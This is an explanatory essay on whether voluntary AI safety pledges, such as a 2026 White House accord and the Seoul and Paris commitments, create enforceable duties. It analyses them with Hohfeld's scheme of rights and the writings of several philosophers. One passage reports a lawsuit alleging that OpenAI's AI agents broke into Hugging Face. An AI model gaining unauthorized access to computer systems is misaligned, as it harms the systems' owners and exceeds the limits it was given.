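# Do voluntary AI safety principles create enforceable duties?

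## What AI companies have promised, and in what words

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public statements, not required by law, in which AI companies say how they will or should limit the dangers of their own systems. Since the late 2010s, companies have issued them alone, jointly with competitors, and together with governments. The commitments typically cover testing how much a model could help someone build a weapon, protecting it from theft, and letting outsiders examine it. A company's obligations under such a statement depend on the wording, whom the company made it to, and the law where the company does business.

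### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a one-page document titled both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The six leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks explained in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The term usually means a machine far more capable than any human.

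The signing followed a lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. Most of them, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, left without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The accord concerns "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones at a given time. It describes four layers of controls and audits for each company that trains and deploys them:

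1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and their "alignment" (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend), with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
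3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this, receives the reports, and ensures that the company fixes what they reveal.

The Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the companies already did some of these things or had promised to. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had earlier committed to independent evaluators.

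The accord's verbs matter more than the four layers it lists. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose national security conditions on foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin held the accord to the same standard in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signers wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. According to Martin, a government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had failed to live up to them. Martin found "will" only near the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices. The companies also had the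 most reason to want that part. Earlier in September, Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that AI companies could work together on safety, and Martin thought the President's signature might plausibly signal that federal enforcers would tolerate such cooperation.

Another sentence near the end complicates this reading. The signers call the controls and audits critical to a safe future, whether or not anyone requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. That wording is much closer to a promise than a statement that companies should do something, which gives an opinion about good conduct that could equally apply to a rival. The accord therefore contains a recommendation to the industry and an undertaking by the six to follow it.

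Press reports blurred the difference between an order and advice, so someone who knew the accord only from the news could take it for either. ANI wrote, in its own words, that companies "must" act and that the document "mandates" the layers. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) kept the word "should" and added that the accord carries no legal weight.

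Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord sets no consequence for a breach. *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, lists what is missing: a legal requirement, penalties, a federal agency to supervise compliance, and a process for the government to certify it. Outlook India pointed out that the accord also creates no new offence and does not let the government fine a company or block a model. It does leave room for later legislation, with the remark that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

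On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories, and the White House announced dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives these steps, with the verb that governs each:

| Step | Date | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" |
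| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

The dates are a real change. In September, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for one, and no one could have called that a breach. From 1 January 2027, the same company will have missed a deadline. The board review commitment is weaker, since a company that aims to hold the meeting but fails has still done what it promised. Reuters mentions no penalty for missing any of the four.

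### Principles, pledges and safety frameworks

The accord is one kind of voluntary commitment among several, and the kinds differ in who makes them and how much detail they contain.

Company principles are the oldest and most general of these promises. In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial, and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue, including weapons. A company can meet the objectives to a greater or lesser degree, but the second list was a set of plain refusals that a single weapons contract would have contradicted. Google removed that list in February 2025. Because statements in one document can differ this much in strength, anyone asking whether "the principles" bind a company should usually specify which sentence they mean.

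A pledge is a voluntary commitment that a company makes jointly with other companies or to a government. One of the best-known dates from 21 July 2023, when the White House under President Joe Biden announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments meant to ensure that their AI products were safe before release (Associated Press, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards*, 2023). Microsoft and Amazon joined that pledge but not the 2026 accord, which Martin judged close in spirit to the 2023 document but less detailed.

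The second dates from May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. They promised to publish documents explaining how they would handle severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. That last promise is much stricter than anything in the 2026 accord, although the companies would set the thresholds themselves.

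The newest pledge besides the accord is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026), six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They also promised outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that promise applies to it. The pledge sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

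A day later the Dutch government published what appears to be the same text under another name, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Its opening refers to a "common responsibility" for building safe AI and a "collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions". It adds that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. This is a reasonable description of the problem but a poor way to assign duties, because if all the signatories together are responsible for protecting citizens, a citizen who is harmed cannot tell from those words which of them failed.

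Safety frameworks are the most detailed kind of promise. In these documents, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability calls for. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and version 3.0 in February 2026. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, called version 3.0 "detailed and serious". Sofi also noted that Anthropic was hiring a manager with at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence to design tests of what its models could do in those fields. No outside rule required the post, so companies do spend money on voluntary commitments.

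Sofi's complaint was about who the new manager would answer to. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states, and its inspectors work under an international treaty. The people who do comparable work inside AI companies answer to a chief executive and a board. The Organisation cannot make a company hand over its test results or consult anyone before it releases a model. A company can write a long, technical framework in good faith and still be the only judge of whether it has complied.

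### Duties, aspirations and enforcement

Arguments about these documents often go wrong because people use "commitment", "obligation" and "binding" for different things. A few terms need fixed meanings.

A *duty* is a requirement to do or refrain from doing something, and breaching it is a wrong. It may be moral, legal or both. An *aspiration* is a stated ideal that one can fall short of without breaching a duty. If a company hopes to make AI useful to all of humanity and makes it useful to half, nobody would say that it has wronged the other half merely by falling short.

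An *enforceable duty* is one where some person or body can obtain a remedy or a penalty through a court or regulator if the duty is breached. A *remedy* puts things right for the party who suffered the breach. A court may order the wrongdoer to pay compensation or to do what it failed to do. A *penalty* punishes the wrongdoer, typically with a fine paid to the state, not the victim. A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to supervise some kind of conduct and act against breaches. The main example here is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

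In a *private lawsuit*, a person, company or association sues on its own behalf, without waiting for the state to act. On the day of the White House accord, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The claim rests on a state law about unauthorized access to computers, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plaintiffs did not need a voluntary commitment for that claim, because the statute already imposed a duty.

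Even without enforcement, a company that breaks its word may lose customers and investors, and politicians may respond with legislation. Outlook India took "morally binding" to mean this sort of political and reputational pressure. The pressure may work well, but it is not enforcement in the sense used here, because nobody who applies it has to establish that the company broke its commitment, and the company may escape it entirely if the public isn't paying attention.

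### Three questions in one

People who ask whether a commitment is binding are usually asking three things at once:

1. Does the text state a duty?
2. Does the company owe that duty to anyone in particular?
3. Can anyone enforce it?

The answers can differ, as in these three invented sentences. The first two are from a company's website, and the third is from its signed contract with a business customer.

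- "We believe that advanced AI should benefit everyone."
- "We will give the government's testers a week with each new model before we release it."
- "We will tell the customer within 72 hours if anyone steals the customer's data."

The website's statement of belief is an aspiration because it does not specify an act, a date or anyone who must act. The second and third questions therefore do not apply to it.

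The sentence about testers, by contrast, specifies who must act, what they must do and by when, so anyone who knows the facts can tell whether the company complied. It also identifies the government as a party with a special interest in performance. If the company releases a model after two days, the government can complain that the company broke its word to the government in particular, and if the testers are busy that month, the government can let the company off. On an ordinary reading, then, the company owes the government a duty, but without a contract or statute behind the sentence, the government cannot enforce it in court. A small change of wording can make it unclear to whom the company owes the duty. "We will test each new model for a week before we release it" is just as definite, but it is hard to say who could excuse the company from it, or who exactly is wronged if the company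 skips the test.

The data-theft clause gets three yeses. It states a duty, the company owes it to the customer, and the customer can sue.

A duty can be enforceable even if it is not owed to a particular person. For example, a law might require every AI company to file an annual safety report and let a regulator fine those that do not. The regulator could collect the fine even if no individual could claim to be owed the report.

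The White House accord is mixed on the first question. "We believe each company should" states no duty, but "committed to doing this" comes close. Its content is also uneven. Whether a company has hired an external auditor is a plain fact, but whether its controls are "robust" is open to dispute, because the signers didn't define that word or "alignment" or propose a way to measure either, as the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* took the opposite view and called the commitments "explicit and clear". Cato is right that the accord is clear about which four layers a company should have, and Jarovsky is right that it is unclear about how good they should be. A company could set up all four badly, and it would be difficult to prove from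 the accord alone that it had broken its word.

The accord contains hints about whom a company's promise is owed to, but it does not settle the question. The signers wrote that companies should build trust with "customers and the public", which identifies people who are supposed to benefit. It does not follow that a company owes them anything, since a person can promise a friend to look after a garden without owing that promise to everyone who enjoys the flowers. The President and five other companies also signed, and any of them might say that the promise was made to them.

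As for the third, the accord itself gives nobody the means to enforce it. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but did not define its powers. Asked which agencies would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he did not name the FTC. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), an interviewer asked about enforcement, and Aalok Mehta, who directs AI work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, named the FTC. Mehta explained that a company that publicly commits to something and then does not do it may be deceiving people, and the FTC can act against deception. That power comes from consumer protection law, which was in force long before the accord.

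## Rights and duties: who owes what to whom

Whether the signers of the White House accord owe anything to customers or the public depends on what makes one party owe a duty to another. Most work on that question starts from the American law professor Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complained that judges used the word "right" for four different legal relations and often switched between them in the middle of an argument.

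### Hohfeld's eight positions

Suppose a woman owns a field. Her neighbour has a duty to her to stay off it, so she has a right in the strict sense. Hohfeld thought "claim" was the best word for this kind of right, and from here on "claim" is short for claim-right. She may also walk across the field herself. People call that a right too, but it only means that she has no duty to keep off. Hohfeld called this a "privilege", while later writers such as Kramer, in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights*, prefer "liberty". She can sell the field, which changes who has to stay off it, so she has a power. Her neighbour cannot sell it, so the owner has an immunity.

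Each of these has a correlative, which is the position of the person on the other side. Each also has an opposite, which is what the same person has if she lacks it. That makes eight positions in all:

| Position | Correlative | Opposite | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | No-claim | John lent Mary £100. He has a claim to repayment, and she has a duty to repay him. |
| Liberty | No-claim | Duty | Anyone may whistle in the street. Passers-by have no claim that the whistler stop. |
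| Power | Liability | Disability | A shopper can accept a seller's offer and so put them both under duties. Until then the seller has a liability. |
| Immunity | Disability | Liability | A man cannot sell his neighbour's car. The neighbour has an immunity, and the man has a disability. |

The woman's liberty to enter her field is the absence of its opposite, a duty to stay out. She could have that liberty and also a duty to enter, for instance if she has promised to meet a vet there at noon.

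A liberty protects its holder less than people expect, because it doesn't by itself put a duty on anyone else. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling someone to eat it if he can, without agreeing to leave him alone while he tries. He wrongs nobody by eating it, but an owner who holds the dish so tightly that he can't eat doesn't wrong him either. In a 1956 essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*, the legal scholar Glanville Williams described a real case of someone mistaking a liberty for a duty on another person. English writers used to say that subjects have a right to petition Parliament. In the 1890s a man took this to mean that his Member of Parliament had a duty to present his petition, and sued when the Member refused. He lost because the "right" was mostly a liberty, meaning that petitioning was not an offence.

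Hohfeld's term "liability" can also mislead. It means that somebody can change a person's legal position by using a power, whereas in ordinary speech it suggests a debt or a fault. A Virginia statute made certain men "liable to serve as jurors", but Hohfeld pointed out that none of them yet had a duty to serve. A man would have that duty only once the court officers took the steps to summon him.

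Hohfeld used the same idea to explain what happens when a business "holds itself out" to the public. An innkeeper has a liability, and each traveller has a power. By asking for a room and offering to pay, the traveller puts the innkeeper under a duty to take him in. Until then, the innkeeper has no duty to lodge him. The innkeeper can end his liability by going out of business, but not just by announcing that he has changed his mind, whereas someone who makes an ordinary offer can usually withdraw it that way. So even where a public statement has legal effects, it may not give each member of the public a claim right away.

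### What correlativity settles

The correlativity thesis says that X has a claim against Y that Y do A if and only if Y owes X a duty to do A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a claim in almost exactly this way, with an employee's wages as the example. The claim and the duty are the same relation described from each side. David Lyons, in *The Correlativity of Rights and Duties* (1970), compared it to left and right: if Alvin is standing on Bernard's right, Bernard must be on Alvin's left. The claim and the duty must also have the same content. If Bernard owes Alvin ten dollars, Alvin's claim corresponds to Bernard's duty to pay him, not to any duty Bernard may have to apologize.

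The thesis is true by definition, but it covers only duties that Y owes *to X*. It leaves open whether every duty is owed to someone.

Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, thought that not every duty comes with a right. A duty was originally something due to another person, like a debt, but people now use the word for any action that morality, law or conscience requires. A driver has a legal duty to stop at a red light, for example, but often no particular person can claim that the driver owes it to them. Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, likewise saw no conceptual reason why every duty should come with a right.

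Charity is the standard hard case. Most people think that someone with plenty of money has a duty to give some of it away, yet none of the many suitable recipients can demand a donation. Feinberg treats charity as a real duty with no matching claim. This seems better than saying that charity is merely a good thing to do, or that the donor owes it to the needy as a group. A rich person who never gives anything has failed to do something required, but a donor who picks a hospital over a shelter has not wronged the shelter. A company that promised to lend "some of our computing power to outside safety researchers" would be in a similar position. It would break its word if it lent none, but the promise alone would not give any single applicant grounds to complain about a refusal.

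According to Lyons, people who say that rights and duties correlate usually mean at least that every right implies a duty, even if some duties imply no right. Lyons doubted this too. The constitutional right of free speech in the United States, for example, is an immunity, and its correlative is that Congress lacks the power to pass certain laws. If Congress passes one anyway, the law is void, but its members have not committed an offence and nobody can sue them for voting for it. Lyons then imagined that the First Amendment was repealed but Congress passed no new restrictions. People could still say what they had said before, with the same protection against assault, but they would no longer have the constitutional right.

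The thesis stated above is only about claims, so none of this affects it. But anyone who argues "they have a right, so the company has a duty" needs to say which of the four kinds of right they mean.

Theorists also disagree about whether the right or the duty comes first. Raz held that a right is the *reason* for a duty, so one right can support many duties, including new ones as circumstances change. For example, he thought the old right to take part in politics now justifies a moral duty on governments to publish their plans, because modern bureaucracies are so complex. If Raz is correct, someone could argue from people's interest in safety that AI companies have duties no company has ever written down. On a plainer reading of Hohfeld, the claim and the duty are the same relation, so neither can justify the other.

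### What makes a duty owed to someone

Hohfeld's scheme pairs claims with directed duties, meaning duties owed to someone, but it gives no test for identifying to whom a duty is owed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scheme is widely accepted despite disagreements over details, but the question of what rights do for their holders is much more contentious. The two main answers are the will theory and the interest theory.

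The will theory, whose best-known defender was the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, holds that X has a claim if X controls Y's duty. Hart called the claim-holder a "small-scale sovereign", and Kramer divides the holder's control into three stages. Before any breach, the holder can keep the duty in force or cancel it. After a breach, the holder can go to court or let the matter drop. After winning in court, the holder can insist on the remedy or waive it. A lender has this control over a borrower's duty to repay a loan.

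On the will theory, babies have no claim against cruelty, however wrong it is, because they cannot waive a duty or decide whether to sue. Hart accepted this in 1955 and thought that talk of babies' rights added nothing to talk of duties towards them, although he later partly retreated. Adults can lack claims on this theory too. A typical minimum-wage law does not let workers agree to less, since employers would then press them to agree. Because workers cannot waive the employer's duty, the will theory implies that they have no claim to the minimum wage. The Scottish philosopher Neil MacCormick found it absurd that people should have claims over their trinkets, which they can waive, but none where the law protects their most vital interests too firmly to allow a waiver.

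Kramer admits that most of these objections depend on the assumption that babies and workers have claims, so they may not persuade a committed will theorist. He therefore added an objection that doesn't depend on it. Hart's formula requires a power to keep the duty in force as well as a power to cancel it. But a debt normally stays in force without the lender doing anything, so the lender exercises no power to keep it in force. Taken strictly, the formula would leave hardly any claims even in private law, where will theorists think claims belong. A will theorist could require only the power to cancel, though Kramer thinks such modest versions give up what was distinctive about the theory.

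MacCormick, Raz and Kramer all defend the interest theory. For Raz, X has a right if some aspect of X's well-being is a sufficient reason, other things being equal, for holding someone else to be under a duty. For Kramer, X has a claim if a duty inherently protects some aspect of X's situation that is typically good for a being like X, and X is the kind of being that can have claims. Babies and workers on the minimum wage easily meet these conditions.

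The usual counterexample is the third-party beneficiary, a person who gains from a promise made to somebody else. In Hart's example, retold in course notes from Pomona College, X promises Y to look after Y's mother. The mother benefits, but Hart thought that only Y has the right. Kramer's word "inherently" excludes people who gain by accident. If Mary repays John and he spends the money on bread, the baker gains, but Mary could have done her duty without benefiting the baker. X, however, can't keep the promise without looking after the mother, so by Kramer's test she seems to have a claim of her own.

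Third-party cases may be less of a problem for the interest theory than they seem. Feinberg gave the example of a man who buys life insurance and names his wife as beneficiary. When he dies, she has a right to the money, although the insurer promised her nothing. A will theorist can reply that she has the right because she is now the one who can demand the money or waive it, so such cases do not clearly favour either theory. Infants seem a more serious problem for the will theorist, who has to deny that they have rights, when most people are surer that they do than they are of any theory of rights. Some philosophers combine the two theories, but the choice between them matters mainly in less typical cases. Both give a claim to a customer with an ordinary contract, but they disagree about whether the public has one.

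### A safety sentence with three kinds of force

This invented sentence is typical of a safety framework: "We will not release a model above risk level X without safeguards Y; we may revise this policy." It could be (a) a policy statement on a company's website, with no legal force, (b) a term in the company's contract with a business user, or (c) a statutory duty on all AI developers, in which case "we" would mean the lawmakers, and only they could revise it.

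The bystander in the table has never dealt with the company but could suffer if someone misused the model. The rival is another AI company. The table gives only legal positions, on the assumption that no other law applies to the release.

| | (a) Statement of policy | (b) Contract term | (c) Statutory duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Claim: none. Liberty: to release without Y. Power: to rewrite the policy. Immunity: the other three cannot put it under a duty. | Claim: none under this term. Liberty: to release without Y, except as regards the user. Power: to revise the term. Immunity: the bystander and rival cannot alter the term. | Claim: none. Liberty: to release with Y, or not at all. Power: none over the rule. Immunity: the other three cannot alter its duty. |
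| **User** | Claim: none. Liberty: to stop using the company's models. Power: none. Immunity: none. | Claim: that the company not release without Y. Liberty: to stop using the models, if the contract allows. Power: to waive the duty, or to sue. Immunity: none against revision. | Claim: disputed. Liberty: to stop using the models. Power: none to waive the duty. Immunity: against revision by the company. |
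| **Bystander** | Claim: none. Liberty: to protest. Power: none. Immunity: none. | The same as in (a), unless the contract gives bystanders rights. | Claim: disputed. Liberty: to protest. Power: none to waive the duty. Immunity: against revision by the company. |
| **Rival** | Claim: none. Liberty: to release its own model without Y. Power: none. Immunity: none. | The same as in (a). | Claim: doubtful. Liberty: to release its own model only with Y. Power: none to waive the duty. Immunity: against revision by the company. |

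Under (a), "we will not" creates no legal duty. The company is legally free to release the model, and the other three have only no-claims. If the words bind the company morally, the same eight positions can describe who has moral claims. The company can still change duties within its own staff by rewriting the policy. Staff generally have to follow their employer's instructions, so the policy may oblige an engineer to hold a model back. But the engineer owes that duty only to the company, which can waive it.

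Under (b), the company has a duty to the user and a liberty with respect to the bystander. In Hohfeld's example, if the owner of a salad contracts with one person never to eat it, he wrongs that person by eating it but wrongs nobody else. Similarly, a company that releases without the safeguards breaches its duty to the user who has the contract but breaches no duty to the bystander, even if the bystander is the one who gets hurt. The user can also waive the safeguards, perhaps for a discount, and the bystander has no say. A contract could protect bystanders better, for example by naming the people near a user's laboratory as beneficiaries, which would put them in something like the position of the wife in Feinberg's insurance case.

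Under (c), the theories of rights give different answers. The bystander can't release the company from a statutory duty or decide whether the state will prosecute, so for Hart the company does not owe the duty to the bystander. Feinberg described subjects in much the same position in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where the sovereign owed God a duty to treat them well but did not owe it to them, so he could harm them without wronging them.

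For an interest theorist, who has a claim depends on what the safeguards do. If Y stops the model from helping people to make weapons, there is a good case that the duty inherently protects bystanders and so gives them claims. If Y only stops thieves from copying the model, it protects bystanders less directly, and their case is weaker. The rival's case looks weaker still. The rival may gain if its competitors have to follow the rule, but the rule can serve its purpose whether or not the rival gains. Having a claim in this sense does not guarantee a right to sue, because the statute may leave enforcement to a regulator.

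### The power to revise

The most important words in the contract are the last five, "we may revise this policy". If the company can revise the term whenever it likes, it has a power to end its own duty. The user has a correlative liability, which means that the company can end the user's claim and the user has no immunity. This follows from the definitions, whatever the company's character. A company that never uses the power still has it, just as Congress, in Lyons's example, would have the power to restrict speech even if it never did so.

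Whether the user still has a claim depends on how revision works. Kramer imagines that Melanie has a claim against a punch in the face from Luke, but that Luke can cancel it by clenching his fist or moving his arm towards her. Luke's way of breaking the duty is also his way of ending it, so Melanie has no claim at all. Most revision clauses are not quite that bad, and they range from worthless to strong:

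- If releasing the model itself counts as a revision, the user is in Melanie's position and has no claim.
- If the company must publish the new text first, the user has a claim that it not release the model under the old text without Y. The company can get round this by publishing a minute before the release.
- If a revision takes effect only after 60 days' notice, the user has a claim and an immunity for those 60 days, which may be long enough to object or to find another supplier.
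- If a revision needs the user's consent, the user has an immunity for as long as the contract lasts.

If a statute tells companies to follow their own published policies and lets them amend those policies freely, the duty is legal and someone may enforce it, but each company still controls what it has to do. The freedom to amend matters because companies do revise these policies, as Anthropic has done with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

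A company can have the power to revise its safety framework without the liberty to use that power. Hohfeld's example was a landowner who contracts with one person not to sell to another. He can still transfer the land, but he breaches his duty by doing so. An AI company could keep the power to amend its framework and also contract with a customer not to weaken it for a year. If the company weakened the framework during that year, the new text would become its policy, but the customer could complain that the change itself breached the contract.

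## The argument that rights without matching duties are only rhetoric

A customer whose supplier can revise the contract at will has a weak claim. Many public statements about rights give people even less, because nobody has a duty that matches them. For more than two centuries, philosophers have argued that such statements are only rhetoric. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

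1. *Duty.* If someone has a right to something, somebody else has a duty to provide it or not to interfere with it.
2. *Bearer and content.* It must be possible to tell who has that duty and what it requires.
3. *Enforcement.* There must be some effective way to make that person perform it.
4. *Conclusion.* A declared right that fails any of these tests is rhetoric, even if it is useful as a slogan.

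"Right" here means a claim in Hohfeld's sense. Few philosophers defend the whole argument, but a philosopher who does not accept enforcement as a test can still accept the rest.

### Bentham on the French declaration

The most famous early version comes from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *Critique of the Doctrine of Inalienable, Natural Rights*, an extract from his essay *Anarchical Fallacies*. He was attacking the French revolutionaries' Declaration of Rights, which listed liberty, property, security and resistance to oppression as "natural and imprescriptible" rights. Bentham took this to mean that people have these rights before any government exists and that no government can abolish them. He called natural rights "simple nonsense", and natural rights that no government could abolish "nonsense upon stilts".

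Bentham argued that where there is no government there are no laws, and stronger people can take whatever they like. Anyone living that way has good reason to wish for rights. But a reason for wishing that a right existed is not the right, just as "hunger is not bread". He thought that contracts, too, got their binding force from government.

He also objected on practical grounds that the declaration used words like "property" and "liberty" without the exceptions that any workable law needs, and he thought it encouraged people to rebel whenever a government fell short. He wanted lawmakers to describe each right specifically, ask whether society would be better off with it at that time, and abolish it if it later did more harm than good.

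Bentham still held this view in 1831, when he wrote that rights are "the fruits of the law, and of the law alone". In the same passage, reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Jeremy Bentham on rights as a creation of the state alone (1831)*, he admitted that there could be very strong reasons for wanting a law.

Bentham's remark about hunger is correct, and people who believe in moral rights can accept it. Declaring that everyone has a right to food does not feed anyone. The weak point in his argument is the assumption that only law can create a right. Tasioulas (2007), in *The Moral Reality of Human Rights*, gave the example of slaves in the United States before abolition. Most people would say the slaves had rights that their owners violated. That is different from saying the law should have given them rights, although it is a good reason for changing the law. Bentham could condemn slavery for the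 misery it caused, but he could not say that it deprived the slaves of something they already had a right to.

### Geuss and James on enforcement

The strongest modern version of this argument makes enforcement part of what a right is. The Cambridge philosopher Raymond Geuss defended it in an interview, *Human Rights A Very Bad Idea* (Geuss and Hamilton, 2013). He said the idea of a right makes sense where a political authority grants the right, some agency decides when someone has violated it, and some agency enforces it. People usually appeal to human rights where those conditions are missing, for example when a regime tortures its prisoners and no court will stop it. Geuss thought they were borrowing the idea of a legal right without anything that gave it content.

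Geuss called talk of unenforced human rights "white magic" and "puffery". Suppose everyone in a village believes that Geuss is a witch who can make trespassers ill by thinking about them. They will probably stay off his land, but this false belief will protect his property only as long as they hold it. He thought that a natural right can work only in this way, unless God actually enforces it. He also said that the United Nations' human rights system has no appropriate "teeth", because powerful countries act on violations only when it suits them.

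Susan James, a British philosopher, defended a similar view in *Rights as Enforceable Claims* (2003). According to Tasioulas, her conditions for an enforceable claim go well beyond courts and police. The people with the duty must know what to do and how, and their society must value the right and have arrangements that support it. Meckled-Garcia (2005) objected that if rights are just enforceable claims, nobody can deny that a right exists once a state effectively enforces the claim. For example, a slave-owner would have had a right to the return of an escaped slave wherever the courts reliably sent slaves back.

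Even on this view, a court cannot enforce a duty until it knows who owes the duty and what the duty requires.

### Feinberg's world without rights

A claim has a matching duty by definition, but the definition does not explain why it matters whether people have claims. Feinberg tried to explain this by imagining Nowheresville, where people are kinder than in the real world but have no rights.

The people of Nowheresville give to charity, obey the law and follow demanding consciences. Masters reward servants for especially good work because a reward seems fitting, but no servant is entitled to one. People even make contracts, but each party owes performance to God or to a ruler, never to the other party. If two drivers collide, neither has grounds to complain to the other, whoever was at fault.

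Feinberg thought the people of Nowheresville lack the practice of claiming. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can say that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones, or someone acting for him, can demand it as his due. People in Nowheresville may suffer discrimination or go without things they need, but it does not occur to them to demand better treatment as their due. Feinberg believed that being able to make such demands is a large part of self-respect. He compared the situation to that of a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy is happy to apologize to his father, who punished him, but hates apologizing to his brother, because that would mean admitting that his brother is someone he can wrong.

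### Manifesto rights

Feinberg defined a right as a valid claim against someone. That definition causes difficulties for documents like the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to "periodic holidays with pay". An orphan in a very poor country needs food and schooling, but there may be no one who could plausibly have a duty to provide them. The orphan then has a claim *to* these things but not *against* anyone. Feinberg called this a right in the "manifesto sense".

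Feinberg was more sympathetic to manifesto rights than Bentham would have been. He agreed that they involve some rhetoric, but did not think they were only rhetoric. He argued that a need is always a reason in support of a claim, even when nobody is yet in a position to meet it, and he described such claims as the seed from which rights grow. People who write as if the rights already existed are really urging states to recognize them and to let them guide policy now, which he considered "a valid exercise of rhetorical license".

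The blog post *Geuss on rights* (2011) similarly defended rights talk against Geuss, as unobjectionable even if it only expressed a moral view about what would be desirable. But Geuss complained that people who talk this way imply something more, and he has a point. Feinberg's licence for such talk works well among readers who know how to interpret a manifesto, but someone who takes the declaration literally and looks for the person who owes them a paid holiday may not find anyone.

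### O'Neill on who has the duty

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill considered that outcome cruel. In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), she wrote that proclaiming such rights can amount to mocking the poor. Her argument depends on distinguishing liberty rights from rights to goods and services.

O'Neill uses "liberty rights" to mean claims that other people not interfere, such as the right not to be tortured, rather than "liberties" in Hohfeld's sense. The matching duty falls on everyone, and everyone can perform it at the same time. As Feinberg remarked, a person can perform hundreds of millions of such duties at once by minding his own business. Someone who breaks the duty may also be easy to identify. A torture victim may know exactly who did it, even in a country with ineffective courts.

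A right to food is different, because someone has to grow the food, pay for it and deliver it. O'Neill pointed out that it would make no sense for every person on earth to owe each hungry person a tiny share of a meal. Some institution has to decide who provides how much to whom. Her example was a woman who does not receive maternity benefits. If the law requires her employer to pay, she can complain to the employer. If nobody has assigned the duty, she does not know where to complain, and it is not even clear that anyone has wronged her.

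Philosophers call this the claimability objection. According to it, a right to goods or services exists only where institutions have specified the duties and assigned them to someone. O'Neill does not require the institutions to enforce those duties well, so her test is easier to pass than Geuss's. On her view, people living under a brutal regime do have a right not to be tortured.

She did not conclude that rich people may ignore poor ones. She relied on an old distinction between perfect and imperfect obligations:

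- A *perfect obligation* is one that a person owes to particular others, who have a claim to its performance. Repaying a debt is an example.
- An *imperfect obligation* requires something of a person but gives nobody in particular a claim, and it usually leaves some choice about whom to help and how much. Charity is the usual example.

O'Neill argues that people have an imperfect obligation to help those in extreme need and that, where useful, they should also help build institutions that would give the needy real rights. In *The Dark Side of Human Rights* (2005), she again argued that anyone who wants rights to be more than aspirations has to take the matching obligations seriously.

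### How much difference there is between the two kinds of right

One reply to O'Neill is that her two kinds of right are more alike than she suggests. The American philosopher Henry Shue had argued that all basic rights carry three duties: to avoid depriving people, to protect them from being deprived by others, and to help those who have been deprived. This view has become common, and Phillips (2020), in *The Structure of Human Rights*, described the formula "respect, protect, and fulfil" as almost a mantra of human rights institutions.

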